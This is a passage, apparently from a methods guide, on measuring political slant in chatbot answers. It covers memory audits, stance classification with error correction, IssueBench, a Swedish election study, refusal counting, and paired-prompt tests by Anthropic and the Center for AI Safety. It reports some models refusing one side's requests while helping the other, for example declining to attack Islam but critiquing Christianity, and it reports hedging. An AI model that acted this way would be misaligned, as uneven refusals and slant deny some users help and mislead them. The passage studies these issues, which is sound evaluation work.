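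The web version and the API also differ in which sources they cite and how often they moderate responses, which could affect slant more directly. In a study by Schatto-Eckrodt and colleagues, reported by The Decoder, two conservative German outlets, welt.de and bild.de, made up about 13% of the references in ChatGPT's web version but 2% through the API. Both outlets belong to Axel Springer, which licenses content to OpenAI. In *Dual Standards*, Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026) found that the web versions of ChatGPT and Gemini moderated 18% of responses to sensitive statements, compared with 13% and 9% through the API. If moderation affects one side's requests more, an API test will underestimate the slant that users encounter. Testing the product avoids this problem but makes it hard to tell whether the model, the search tool or the company's instructions caused the slant.

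### A field audit of ChatGPT accounts

Memory is especially hard to simulate. In *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025) set up new ChatGPT accounts for invented partisan users and repeated the users' political statements up to ten times. ChatGPT saved nothing to memory until the researchers discussed the views at greater length.

*What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), from Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP), avoided this problem by using accounts that already had a history. Between 31 October and 3 November 2026, the researchers recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races. Participants told the researchers their party, ideology and voting intention, which the researchers did not pass on to ChatGPT. A browser extension then used each participant's account to send ChatGPT questions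 about candidates' positions, the current administration, voting advice and local election news.

The extension sent every question four times, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Two model graders from different companies, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1, rated each answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to 3 (favours the Republican side). Each grader received all four answers together, in random order, with no indication of which ones had used memory.

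The repeats are necessary because ChatGPT never gives exactly the same answer twice. If a researcher compared one answer with memory to one without, any difference in slant could be due to memory or to chance. As a diagram in the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) shows, the researchers took the average gap between answers from different settings and subtracted the gap between answers from the same setting. Let $M_1$ and $M_2$ be the ratings with memory and $N_1$ and $N_2$ the ratings without it. One way to write the calculation is

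$$\frac{|M_1-N_1|+|M_1-N_2|+|M_2-N_1|+|M_2-N_2|}{4}-\frac{|M_1-M_2|+|N_1-N_2|}{2}$$

If memory has no effect, all four answers are random draws from the same pool, so the two terms are equal on average and the result is zero. If memory changes the slant, answers from different settings differ more than they would by chance, and the result is positive. For local news questions, ratings differed by at least one point in 38% of pairs from different settings and 24% of pairs from the same setting. Without repeated samples from the same setting, a reader could have attributed the whole 38% to memory.

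Over all questions, the extra gap was 0.12 standard deviations, or roughly 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. If memory had no effect, chance would produce a gap this large less than once in 1,000 audits. The gap doesn't show which way answers moved, so the researchers also measured movement towards the user's own party and found a shift of 0.10 standard deviations. With memory on, 19% of answers were at least one point closer to the user's side and 14% were at least one point further away. Answers to Democrats moved by 0.11 towards their party and answers to Republicans by 0.08 towards theirs, though the Republican figure is not statistically significant by itself.

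These averages combine tasks with different shifts. Answers to Democrats moved most on voting advice (0.24), and answers to Republicans moved most on local news (0.31). Only 2 of 576 voting-advice answers were outright endorsements, both with memory on, so counting only endorsements would have missed the shift.

Princeton CITP concludes that the slant seems to come from what the answers emphasize, partly because it found no change in two other possible sources. With memory on, the websites that ChatGPT cited leaned no further left or right, and software that measures tone detected no change in how positively ChatGPT described each candidate. The order of the candidates more directly suggests a change in emphasis. For Democratic users, the share of answers that named the Republican candidate first fell from 56% to 48% with memory on. But the researchers do not report counts of omitted facts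 or loaded terms for issues, so selection and wording could also have contributed.

The researchers say their results are preliminary and may change. Princeton CITP's *ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have voted for* (2026) describes how they repeated the audit between 11 and 14 November with 167 users from the same states. In the repeat, the extra gap was 0.16 standard deviations and the shift towards the user's party was 0.08. The shift is weaker evidence, because chance alone would produce one that large about 7% of the time.

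Outright recommendations rose to 34 of 616 voting-advice answers, split equally between memory on and memory off. The questions were now about whom the user should have voted for, so either the past tense or the end of the election could explain the rise. Separating these explanations would have required asking both versions of the questions on both occasions.

The memory effect is much smaller than the shifts Fu and colleagues got from explicit descriptions, although the scales differ. One possible reason is that many accounts contained little about politics. Before the election, ChatGPT reported past conversations about politics, elections or government for only 41% of participants. The effect is also much smaller than the average rating on a set of news questions that the researchers asked in both rounds, which was about 0.9 points towards the Democratic side each time. That average depends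 on where the graders place neutral. A constant lean in the graders cancels out when the researchers compare answers with and without memory, but it remains in the average.

### How many answers to collect

Repeating a prompt shows how much the answers vary by chance. In Törnberg and Schimmel's multiple-choice experiment, most models gave the same letter in all four runs of most questions. Free text varies more, as the Princeton news answers show. Some researchers reduce the variation by setting the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero, as Fu and colleagues did where they could. This makes a test easier to repeat, but it hides the range of answers users would get at ordinary settings.

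A large sample from one week can also go out of date. MIT CSAIL's *Peering inside political AI* describes a project that queried 12 models nearly every day through the 2024 US election campaign. It used more than 12,000 prompts and collected over 16 million responses between July and November.

The number of answers can give a false impression of precision, because answers on the same topic tend to resemble each other. If a model favours landlords in one answer about rent control, it will probably do so in the next. Suppose a test has 150 topics with nine prompts each, or 1,350 items, and that the correlation between items on the same topic is 0.3. This value is an assumption for the example. The design effect, the factor by which clustering inflates the variance of an average, is

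$$1+(m-1)\rho = 1+(9-1)\times 0.3 = 3.4$$

where $m$ is the number of prompts per topic and $\rho$ is the correlation. Dividing 1,350 by 3.4 gives about 397, so the test is roughly as precise as one with 400 independent items. If half the answers favoured one side, a researcher who ignored the clustering would report a 95% margin of error of about 2.7 percentage points, when the true margin was about 4.9.

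| Design | Items | Design effect | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 topics, 9 prompts each | 1,350 | 3.4 | 397 |
| 150 topics, 18 prompts each | 2,700 | 6.1 | 443 |
| 300 topics, 9 prompts each | 2,700 | 3.4 | 794 |

Doubling the number of topics doubles the effective sample size, whereas writing twice as many prompts on each topic increases it only slightly. With 150 topics and this correlation, the effective sample size could not exceed 500, however many prompts the researcher added to each topic. Repeated answers to one prompt add even less, because they are usually more alike than answers to different prompts on the same topic. The researcher can estimate the real correlation with a pilot test before deciding how to divide the budget.

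## Classifying the stance of what the model writes

Researchers can start analyzing the answers by recording which side each one takes, a method called stance detection. It works on essays, speeches and blog posts as well as explanations, and it takes little enough computing power to run on hundreds of thousands of texts. But a label leaves out most of what a text contains, so the method works best for finding fairly blatant slant.

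### From texts to a net stance

The usual procedure has six steps:

1. Name the target, which should be a proposal that people can support or oppose. A text against rent control can still be for tenants.
2. Define the labels, at least for, neutral, against and refusal, with a written rule for borderline cases such as an answer that argues for one side but concedes a point to the other.
3. Have at least two people label a random sample independently, measure how often they agree, and settle their disagreements.
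4. Choose a classifier, nowadays usually a language model with the label definitions in its prompt, and compare its labels with the human ones.
5. Run the classifier on all the answers.
6. Aggregate the labels for each issue.

One way to aggregate the stance labels is to compute the net stance, which is the share of texts for the target minus the share against it. Faulborn and colleagues' bias formula applies the same subtraction to answers that agree and disagree.

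Suppose a model writes 1,000 texts about rent control, of which 420 support it, 430 are neutral and 150 oppose it. The net stance is (420 − 150) / 1,000 = +0.27. The model wrote nearly three supportive texts for every critical one, but a researcher who looked only for a majority label would report no clear tendency, because no label exceeds 50%.

The net stance obscures differences between models too. A model that wrote 270 supportive texts and 730 neutral ones would also score +0.27, and so would a model that wrote 635 supportive texts, 365 opposing ones and no neutral ones. A reader needs the shares of supportive, neutral and opposing texts as well as the score.

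### Correcting for the classifier's mistakes

Classifiers mislabel some texts, and their mistakes may not cancel out. *IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2026) reports enough detail to show how much this can matter. The lead author labelled 900 model-written texts by hand, and the team compared these labels with their classifier's. The table merges the labels into three categories and leaves out refusals.

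| Human label | Classifier chose "for" | Classifier chose "neutral" | Classifier chose "against" |
|---|---|---|---|
| For (369 texts) | 94% | 6% | Under 1% |
| Neutral (155 texts) | 14% | 78% | 8% |
| Against (340 texts) | 1% | 4% | 95% |

Suppose that a classifier with these error rates produced the rent-control counts. The 42% of texts that it labelled "for" are then a mixture of texts that really are for, some neutral ones and a few that are against. If $f$, $n$ and $a$ are the true shares,

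$$0.94f + 0.14n + 0.01a = 0.42$$

The other two columns give similar equations for 0.43 and 0.15. Solving them with unrounded rates gives 37% of texts for, 52% neutral and 11% against. The net stance barely changes, from +0.27 to +0.25, but neutral texts are now a majority. The classifier had labelled more than a fifth of the neutral texts as for or against, which made the model look more opinionated than it was.

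The corrected shares are also uncertain. The check included only 155 neutral texts, so the classifier's true success rate on them could easily be 83% instead of 78%, which would make the corrected neutral share about 49%.

With two labels, this calculation is called the Rogan–Gladen correction. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) discusses it for content that breaks a platform's rules and warns that the error rates must come from a sample drawn the same way as the main data. Error rates from the IssueBench check would not quite meet this requirement for default answers, because two thirds of the texts it checked came from prompts that asked for a positive or negative treatment.

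Another approach, prediction-powered inference, does not need the table of error rates. The researcher averages the classifier's labels over all the texts, then adds the average difference between human and classifier labels in a random subsample. If the human labels average 0.03 lower, a net stance of +0.27 becomes +0.24. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) tested this in simulations with 500 items, 50 of them with human labels, and a true share of 30%. The 95% intervals contained the true share about 95% of the time, but they were between 19 and 43 percentage points wide, depending on the quality of the classifier's labels, so 50 human labels are too few for most purposes.

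*Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) points out that replacing the classifier's labels with human ones where they exist leaves the errors in all the other labels. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) lists free Python and R software for the proper corrections.

*Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026), which classifies speakers at council meetings, warns that confidence intervals can be badly misleading even when the classifier is 90% accurate. It adds that human labels also contain errors, so a classifier is sometimes right when it disagrees with them.

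### IssueBench

To find out what people ask models to write about, Röttger and colleagues began with 1.77 million opening prompts from five collections of real conversations. They used simple filters and GPT-4 to select 32,100 English prompts about political matters, then grouped similar ones with software. After discarding spam, very toxic groups and some others, they took one issue from each remaining group, for a total of 212. The issues range from cryptocurrency regulation to the Yugoslav Wars. Twenty-five concern crimes or hateful ideologies, on which most people would want a model to take a side.

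The writing tasks came from 8,700 of the same prompts. Four graduate students replaced the issue in each prompt with a placeholder and removed any words that favored one side, but kept spelling mistakes. For example, a user's request for a "positive poeem" about Donald Trump's indictment became a request for a "poeem" about any issue. This produced 3,916 distinct templates. Each of the 212 issues has neutral ("capitalism"), positive ("capitalism being good") and negative forms, so the full set has 212 × 3 × 3,916 = 2,490,576 prompts. The researchers used 1,000 of the templates, and later found that 250 templates with one answer to each prompt would have given almost the same results.

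Each answer received a label on a five-point scale or a separate label for refusal. An "only pro" text presents only the positive side. In a "mostly pro" text, about 90% of the content is positive, perhaps with a caveat at the end. "Neutral" covers both plain description and a rough balance of the two sides. "Mostly con" and "only con" mirror the "pro" labels.

Two of the researchers labelled 500 pilot texts and disagreed on only 14. They then tried 13 language models as classifiers, with eight prompts each. The best, Llama 3.1 70B, had a macro F1 of 0.77. For each label, F1 combines the share of texts deserving the label that the classifier finds with the share of its uses of the label that are correct. Macro F1 is the plain average over the labels, and a perfect score is 1. When the researchers merged "only" with "mostly", the score rose to 0.88. The later check on 900 texts gave 0.78 for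 the full set of labels.

Röttger and colleagues stress that the classifier almost never confused the two sides. In the pilot, it put three of the 347 texts that took a side on the opposite one. It more often gave a side to neutral texts, doing so for 39 of 93 (42%), though the later check found a much lower rate.

#### Default and distorted stance

The published version covers ten models. The team tested eight in November 2024 and the other two, Grok-3-mini and DeepSeek-v3, in July 2025, so the scores are for an earlier generation of models.

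The researchers say a model has a "default stance bias" when it consistently takes a stance that nobody asked for. They counted the issues on which at least half of a model's answers to neutral prompts had the same label, and found 156 to 180 out of 212, depending on the model. GPT-4o-mini had the most, with a neutral majority on 69 issues and a majority for or against on 111. It opposed domestic violence, as one would hope, and stayed neutral on the ethics of abortion. But it also consistently supported gender-inclusive language and reducing carbon emissions, on which Americans are divided.

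A model has a distorted stance bias when it consistently fails to take the side requested in the prompt. GPT-4o-mini followed positive prompts on 167 issues and negative prompts on 197. Some of the failures are welcome, since most developers would want a model to refuse a positive prompt about domestic violence. Across the ten models, purely critical texts were less common on request for issues where purely supportive texts were more common by default (correlation −0.58).

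The researchers also found that models often hedged by adding unrequested opposing points. On 77 issues, at least half of GPT-4o-mini's answers to positive prompts were only "mostly pro". This finding is less reliable than the others because it depends on the boundary where the classifier made most of its mistakes. Of the 99 pilot texts that the classifier labelled "mostly pro", people had labelled 32 "only pro" and 17 neutral.

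#### Comparison with voters

Röttger and colleagues compared the models' net stance on 20 of the issues with votes on the website iSideWith from people who identified as Democrats or Republicans. The models were closer to Democrats on 17 of the 20. On a scale from −1 to 1, the stances of the six models in this comparison differed on average by about 0.27 from those of Democrats and 0.77 from those of Republicans. On same-sex marriage, the models scored between +0.91 and +0.95, while Republican voters scored −0.24. On the ethics of the death penalty, the models were more strongly opposed (about −0.5) than even Democrats, who were almost evenly split.

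The researchers acknowledge that the 20 issues may not represent US politics and that the site's users chose to take part. The two scores are also mismatched, because voters on the site had to answer yes or no, while a model's text can be neutral. A model that always writes balanced texts therefore gets the same score, zero, as an evenly divided electorate.

### Six chatbots and the Swedish election

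A newer study, *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026), applies the method to current models and to Sweden, which has eight parties in parliament. The team, which is led from Chalmers University of Technology and includes Röttger, tested six models before the September 2026 election. They took 97 issues from three popular voter guides, which match users with parties, added ten of their own, and translated 77 IssueBench templates into Swedish. With three forms of each prompt, this gave 24,717 prompts per model and 148,302 responses in total, collected through an API in July and August. Gemini 2.5 Flash classified the responses using the same six labels as IssueBench.

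The table shows on how many of the 107 issues at least half of a model's responses to neutral prompts had one label.

| Model | "Only" or "mostly" for | Neutral | Against | No majority label | Refusals, all prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21 | 31 | 0 | 55 | 0.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 38 | 11 | 0 | 58 | 2.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27 | 43 | 0 | 37 | 0.6% |
| Mistral Large 2512 | 31 | 22 | 0 | 54 | 0.1% |
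| GPT Chat Latest | 7 | 77 | 0 | 23 | 0.2% |
| Grok 4.3 | 50 | 9 | 0 | 48 | 0.7% |

GPT is clearly the most neutral, and Grok takes sides most often. Oddly, no model opposed any proposal in a majority of its responses, even though the list includes proposals to leave the European Union and to imprison children. The wording of the prompts probably explains much of this. In IssueBench, a neutral prompt names a topic, such as capitalism. In the Swedish study, a neutral prompt contains the proposal itself. The example given is a request for an argumentative essay "on why Sweden should adopt the Euro", so a model that argues for the euro is following the prompt.

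One of the proposals would add a third legal gender, and another, which points in the opposite political direction, would repeal the Gender Recognition Act. On a scale from −2 (against) to +2 (for), the five models other than Grok averaged +0.83 on the first and +0.79 on the second. A political preference could hardly explain support for both, so a large part of each score must come from the models going along with the prompt.

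Comparisons between models are more trustworthy because all six received the same wording. Grok was more conservative than the others on the third gender (−0.46) and on repeal (+1.92). It also showed more support than the others for deporting people with dual citizenship (+1.55 against +0.68) and for banning burqas and niqabs in public (+1.36 against +0.54).

Bruinsma and colleagues also measured how far each model was from each party. The Social Democrats were closest to all six models, but by margins too small to rule out chance. In Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), Bruinsma says that the models do not support any party and often end up near the middle of Swedish politics. The lack of a clear favourite is well supported, but "middle" is more doubtful, because a model that wrote only neutral texts would come out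 closest to whichever party gave the most mild answers, whatever that party believed. The parties' answers count as −2, −1, +1 or +2, so such a model would be 1 away from every mild answer and 2 away from every strong one.

The study has not yet appeared in a journal, and the researchers had not finished checking the classifier against human labels on the 540 responses they set aside for this. Gemini 2.5 Flash did better than Llama on the original IssueBench texts, but those were in English. Nobody can correct the shares for classification errors without error rates for the Swedish texts.

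The language of the prompt can also change the stance itself. *Bias in the East, Bias in the West* (2026) used 36,000 prompts in English and Chinese on 60 political issues. On issues related to China, the language of the prompt affected the stance more than whether the model came from the United States or China. On US governance and foreign policy, the model's origin was the better predictor.

### How to count refusals

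Refusals have no stance, but leaving them out can make a model look more willing to answer than it is. Suppose a model receives 1,000 requests, refuses 400, and writes 300 texts for a position, 150 neutral texts and 150 against it. The net stance is +0.25 over the 600 texts and +0.15 over all 1,000 requests. The first figure describes what the model writes, and the second describes what users receive on average. Labelling the refusals neutral would also give +0.15, but it would raise the neutral share of requests from 15% to 55%, and a reader would think the model often writes balanced texts.

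The safest course is to report the refusal rate next to a net stance that excludes refusals. Bruinsma and colleagues do something similar, keeping refusals in the shares but leaving them out of the position scores. The choice hardly matters in their data, because only 0.9% of responses were refusals, but it matters more for some IssueBench models. The smaller Llama model refused most positive prompts on 24 issues but most negative prompts on only four, a difference that a single refusal rate would hide. This is probably because so many of the issues are crimes or hateful ideologies.

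Wachter, Radloff and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?*, use a two-stage statistical model to estimate first how likely a language model is to avoid answering, and then the political leaning of the answers it does give. They found that ordinary models often avoided political statements, which made them doubt earlier claims of partisan bias.

Refusals can also be the main result. In *POW*, Azzopardi and Moshfeghi (2025) told more than two dozen models to write essays from eight extreme political positions and mapped which positions each model would express. Depending on the model, these covered from under 1% to 67% of the political map. Most models would argue for strongly left-wing and socially liberal views but not for authoritarian ones. The researchers acknowledge that a model that fails to argue for a position may be unable rather than unwilling.

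Technical failures need their own category. In the Swedish study, DeepSeek returned 1,720 blank responses, nearly all because it had reached the length limit. Bruinsma and colleagues treated these as missing. Counting them as refusals would have raised DeepSeek's refusal rate from 2.9% to almost 10%.

### What a stance label leaves out

Stance labels are meaningless for some targets. "US Democrats and Republicans" is one of the issues on which GPT-4o-mini was most consistently neutral, but a text that praised the Democrats and attacked the Republicans would be neither for nor against the pair, so the neutral labels are almost useless for measuring partisanship. The Swedish list includes "How does AI affect society?", a question with no side to take.

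The neutral label also combines very different texts. In the Swedish study, it covers responses that are descriptive, explanatory, unclear or roughly balanced. GPT's 77 neutral majorities could therefore come from thorough accounts of both sides or from vague paragraphs that avoid the dispute. Wachter and colleagues cite research that found a similar ambiguity when people choose the middle option on questionnaires. Researchers can reduce this ambiguity by splitting the label into balanced, descriptive and evasive texts, but this requires more human labelling.

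Texts with the same stance can also appeal to different values. Bruinsma and colleagues note that an argument for harsher criminal sentences might stress victims, public order or the authority of the state. All three versions would get the label "only pro".

Stance labels capture one-sided selection and emphasis only coarsely. The five-point scale is finer than Faulborn and colleagues' three labels, but Answer A on rent control still falls between two of its steps. The case against rent control makes up 78% of Answer A's argument, which is too much for "neutral", which excludes any clear tendency, and too little for "mostly con", which means about 90%. If a classifier picks "neutral", Answer A again scores the same as Answer B. If it picks "mostly con", a model that always writes like Answer A has a net stance of −1, the same as a model that never mentions any benefit of rent control.

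## Comparing answers to opposed requests

Researchers use paired prompts to test whether a model helps both sides of an issue equally. They send the model two requests that differ only in the side they concern, then compare the answers. A stance label cannot make this comparison because it describes one text at a time.

Suppose one user asks for a persuasive essay on expanding rent control and another asks for one on ending it. The essay for ending it has five paragraphs and cites the San Francisco finding. The essay for expanding it has three paragraphs, cites nothing, and opens with a warning that the subject is complicated. A stance classifier would label both essays as one-sided, which is what the users wanted. Each user might also be satisfied, because the slant is visible only when the two essays are compared.

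This approach treats bias as inconsistency. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* gives the example of a person who says "I hate cats". If he dislikes all animals equally, he is not biased against cats in particular.

### Two ways to build a pair

One design keeps the topic and reverses the position, as in the two essays on rent control. The other keeps the request and replaces the subject with a counterpart from the opposite political side. For example, a researcher might ask how bad labour unions are, then ask the same about the Chamber of Commerce, a US business lobby.

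Reversing the position is usually safer, because both answers can draw on the same facts. The requests can still differ in strength. Ending rent control is a bigger change than extending it to a few more buildings, and a model that adds more caveats when answering the request for the bigger change may be reacting to its size. Researchers could reduce this problem by asking people on both sides of the issue, before any model answers, whether the two requests are equally strong.

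Researchers can swap the subject of a request to test how a model writes about people, religions, newspapers and movements. But the two answers then draw on different facts, so a difference between them may come from the subjects.

### Anthropic's evaluation

The test in *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses pairs of prompts, mainly reversing the position from one prompt to the other. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had previously compared such answers by hand. The automated version has 1,350 pairs on 150 topics, in nine types of task, including writing a persuasive essay, telling a funny story, evaluating evidence, and saying whether the model would support a policy.

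A model grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, judged the answers for even-handedness, opposing perspectives and refusals. A pair is even-handed if both users get helpful answers of similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence. A pair would fail if one side got three detailed paragraphs and the other got a few bullet points. An answer includes opposing perspectives if it acknowledges the other side, for example through caveats. It counts as a refusal if the model declines to help.

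The grader gives each judgment as a probability. Anthropic applies a cut-off of 0.5 and reports the percentage of pairs on each side, so a pair the grader rates 51% likely to be even-handed counts the same as one it rates 99% likely.

The table gives the scores from November 2025. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a company places before every conversation.

| Model | Even-handedness | System prompt in the test |
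|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | None |
| Grok 4 | 96% | Its own |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | Its own |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | Its own |
| GPT-5 | 89% | None |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | Its own |

Anthropic treats the top four as roughly equal, which seems right because a score of 95% has a margin of error of about two percentage points, given nine pairs per topic and an assumed correlation of 0.3 between pairs on the same topic. Claude's lead over GPT-5 is larger but harder to interpret, because Claude had instructions to be even-handed and GPT-5 had no system prompt. Anthropic acknowledges that system prompts can make an appreciable difference.

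Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views in 46% of its answers, Sonnet 4.5 in 35% (Anthropic first published 28% and later corrected it), Grok 4 in 34% and Llama 4 in 31%. Llama 4 refused most often, at 9%, while Grok 4 hardly ever refused. These overall rates could hide a large difference between answers to liberal and conservative requests. A model with an overall rate of 40% might acknowledge opposing views in 40% of its answers to each side, or in 80% of its answers to conservative requests and none of its answers to liberal ones.

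The even-handedness score has the same limitation. Llama 4 failed on about a third of the pairs, but the score does not show whether one side usually got the better answer. To measure slant, a researcher also needs to record which answer in each failed pair was better.

Anthropic also had to decide how strict the grader should be. If it required words such as "although" to appear in the same place in both answers, almost every pair would fail, but comparing length alone would miss persuasive wording. Anthropic says it chose a "happy medium", so the 95% pass rate depends on the standard it set. The evaluation mostly covers current US politics, tests only single replies, and weights every topic equally, regardless of how much the public cares about it.

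Anthropic now evaluates models in this way before each launch. In a September 2026 system card, the technical report that accompanies a new model, Anthropic gives Claude Mythos 5.1 an even-handedness score of 98.3% without a system prompt, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5. Refusals fell from 5.1% to 2.1%. The gain in even-handedness came from humorous stories that argue for a position and requests to convince the user. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.8, an earlier model, was about as even-handed as Opus 4.7, acknowledged opposing views more often, and refused less often.

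A score of 98.3% means only about 23 of the 1,350 pairs failed, so the test can no longer separate the best models well. The 2025 and 2026 scores also aren't directly comparable, because Anthropic updated the evaluation between them.

### The Center for AI Safety's counterpart pairs

*Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, by researchers at the Center for AI Safety and the University of California, Berkeley, uses the other design. Its benchmark has 50 pairs of subjects, including socialism and capitalism, Barack Obama and Ronald Reagan, and gun control and Second Amendment rights. The researchers ask a model to describe each subject separately as good, bad, right and wrong, using five templates for each description. One template begins "Argue that", and another ends with "Don't hold back!" This gives 50 × 4 × 5 = 1,000 pairs of requests.

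The researchers' main example concerns Islam and Christianity. GPT-5.5 declined to write "a blanket attack on Islam or any religion" and offered to criticise specific doctrines or movements instead, with a short sample. Given the same request about Christianity, it wrote a ten-part critique that ranged from the cover-up of sexual abuse to political authoritarianism. The example is persuasive because the refusal covered all religions, so readers can see that the two answers are inconsistent without deciding how similar Islam and Christianity are.

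A model grader, also GPT-5.5, reads both answers together and compares their rhetoric. The researchers tell it which subject is associated with the left and which with the right, and give it a taxonomy of 38 techniques in seven categories.

| Category | Techniques | An example |
|---|---|---|
| Information selection | 5 | Presenting only the studies that suit one side |
| Framing and emphasis | 8 | Burying a point in the middle of a paragraph |
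| Linguistic manipulation | 8 | Writing "the regime" instead of "the government" |
| Agency and causality | 7 | Writing "mistakes were made" to hide who made them |
| Sourcing and authority | 5 | Calling one source a "respected analyst" and another a "partisan blogger" |
| Rhetorical deflection | 3 | Answering a criticism by pointing to the same fault in an opponent |
| Epistemic double standards | 2 | Demanding strict proof from one side only |

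The grader gives a pair 0 if it finds no asymmetry, 1 for slight bias, and 2 for frequent or overt bias. The researchers average these scores and convert the result into a percentage, where higher means more symmetrical answers. They call this percentage Sentiment Consistency, but "rhetorical consistency" is a clearer name because the grader assesses far more than positive or negative tone.

GPT-5.5 also scores each answer separately for helpfulness, from 0 (unhelpful) to 2 (helpful). The researchers call the average Helpfulness Consistency, although it does not compare the two sides. A model that helped fully with every left-wing subject and refused every right-wing one would score 50%, and so would a model that partly helped with everything.

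The published percentages also do not show which side a model favours. The grader records which side each asymmetry favours, but the rhetorical score counts only its size. A model that favoured the left on 25 pairs of subjects and the right on the other 25 would score badly despite no overall slant.

### Why one model can score 38% and 90%

The researchers also ran Anthropic's public even-handedness test on many of the same models.

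| Model | Rhetorical consistency | Helpfulness | Even-handedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 72.8% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.3% | 64.3% | 90% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% | 90% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 33.2% | 78.8% | 82% |
| Grok 4.3 | 25.2% | 71.5% | 53% |
| Qwen3-14B | 20.9% | 51.6% | 82% |

It is tempting to conclude from GPT-5.5's 38.0% and 90% that the even-handedness test misses most of the bias. But part of the gap comes from the way the scores are calculated:

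$$\text{Even-handedness} = \frac{\text{pairs that pass}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

$$\text{Rhetorical consistency} = 1 - \frac{\text{average bias score}}{2}$$

The same judgments about the same answers can give different scores for even-handedness and rhetorical consistency. Suppose a model produces 100 pairs of answers, of which 90 show slight bias and 10 show frequent bias. If pairs with slight bias pass, even-handedness is 90%. The average bias score is (90 × 1 + 10 × 2) / 100 = 1.1, which gives a rhetorical consistency of 45% under the simplest formula that fits the published figures.

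The calculation explains only part of the gap. GPT-5.5's 38.0% corresponds to an average bias score of 1.24. Since no pair can score above 2, at least 24% of its pairs must have scored 2, while 10% failed the even-handedness test. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, at least 19% of pairs must have scored 2, while 9% failed the test.

The remaining difference could come from the closer attention to wording, the different prompts, or differences between the paired subjects. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to grade the same answers under both sets of instructions.

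The results show that a model can score high on even-handedness and still have a lot of rhetorical asymmetry, at least as this grader judges it. Qwen3-14B, a small open-weight model, matches DeepSeek V4 Pro on even-handedness but scores 12 points lower on rhetoric. For the five larger models, the two measures differ much more in how much bias they indicate than in how they rank the models. The order is almost the same on both, with Gemini, Claude and GPT-5.5 close together at the top, followed by DeepSeek and then Grok 4.3.

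Small differences in the table probably mean little, because the 1,000 pairs of requests cover only 50 pairs of subjects, with 20 for each. If scores for the same pair of subjects have a correlation of 0.3, the 1,000 pairs are about as precise as 149 independent ones.

Even-handedness scores also depend on how a researcher runs the test. According to Tokenfeed, Anthropic's own test gave Opus 4.7 a score of 95%, five points above the figure in the table. The two tests used different graders and may also have used different system prompts.

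The template has an even larger effect on rhetorical consistency. Grok 4.1 Fast, which had the highest rhetorical score of the commercial models in the main comparison (47.4%), scored 71.0% when the request began "Argue that" but only 18.0% with the plain "Tell me how" template. This is probably because "Argue that" clearly asks for advocacy, while a request to explain how bad capitalism is could be asking for either advocacy or an assessment. A model may interpret the second kind of request differently depending on the subject.

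### Hedging and the even-handedness system prompt

A model could score well on rhetorical consistency by being equally vague about everything. The researchers also report helpfulness to expose models that do this. Claude 3 Opus, released in 2024, comes close to doing so. It scored 48.6% on rhetorical consistency, higher than any commercial model in the main comparison, but only 24.4% on helpfulness.

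They found a similar trade-off when they tested Anthropic's system prompt. Anthropic places instructions about even-handedness before every conversation on the Claude website, but not when developers use the model through the API. The researchers added the public instructions to every API request to Claude Opus 4.7.

| Claude Opus 4.7 | Without the instructions | With the instructions |
|---|---|---|
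| Rhetorical consistency | 39.3% | 50.8% |
| Helpfulness | 64.3% | 52.4% |
| Average of the two | 51.8% | 51.6% |

Many answers went from fully helpful to partially helpful, and the average barely moved. The researchers conclude that the system prompt does not remove the bias. However, the fall in helpfulness depends on how they define helpfulness. Under their grading, a brief caveat is acceptable, but substantial hedging or lengthy discussion of opposing views lowers the score. In its system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic counts higher rates of opposing perspectives as better. If the instructions led Claude to present more of the opposing case, its answers would score better on Anthropic's test and worse on the benchmark.

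The researchers describe volunteering opposing views as mostly a matter of style, yet their helpfulness grader penalises answers that go beyond a brief caveat. Whether the added views make an answer less useful depends on the task. A student who needs a debate speech has no use for the opponent's arguments, but someone who asks how bad capitalism is may well benefit from reading the other side.

The researchers say that measuring rhetorical consistency also detects the opposite fault, in which a model uncritically argues for whatever the prompt requests. This is doubtful because the grader checks for asymmetry, and a model that argues equally hard for both sides shows none. With the "Argue that" template, Grok 4.1 Fast scored 99.5% on helpfulness and 71.0% on rhetoric.

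The trade-off can be avoided. The researchers trained Qwen3-14B on about 1,000 prompts, with rewards for balanced framing and for helpfulness. Its rhetorical consistency rose from 20.9% to 61.5%, its helpfulness from 51.6% to 95.1%, and its even-handedness from 82% to 98%. The first two gains are less surprising because the training rewards used criteria similar to those used to measure them, including the same taxonomy of rhetoric. The rise in even-handedness is better evidence of a general improvement because it was measured on Anthropic's prompts, which are quite different from the training prompts.

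### Are the subjects really counterparts?

Obama and Reagan are a plausible pair because both served two terms and both are heroes to their parties. But they made different decisions, and historians have had 28 more years to study Reagan's presidency. An accurate critic would criticise each for different things, perhaps with different amounts of evidence. Bernie Sanders and Donald Trump, another pair in the benchmark, are a worse match. Only Trump has been president, so a model has many more executive decisions to criticise in his case.

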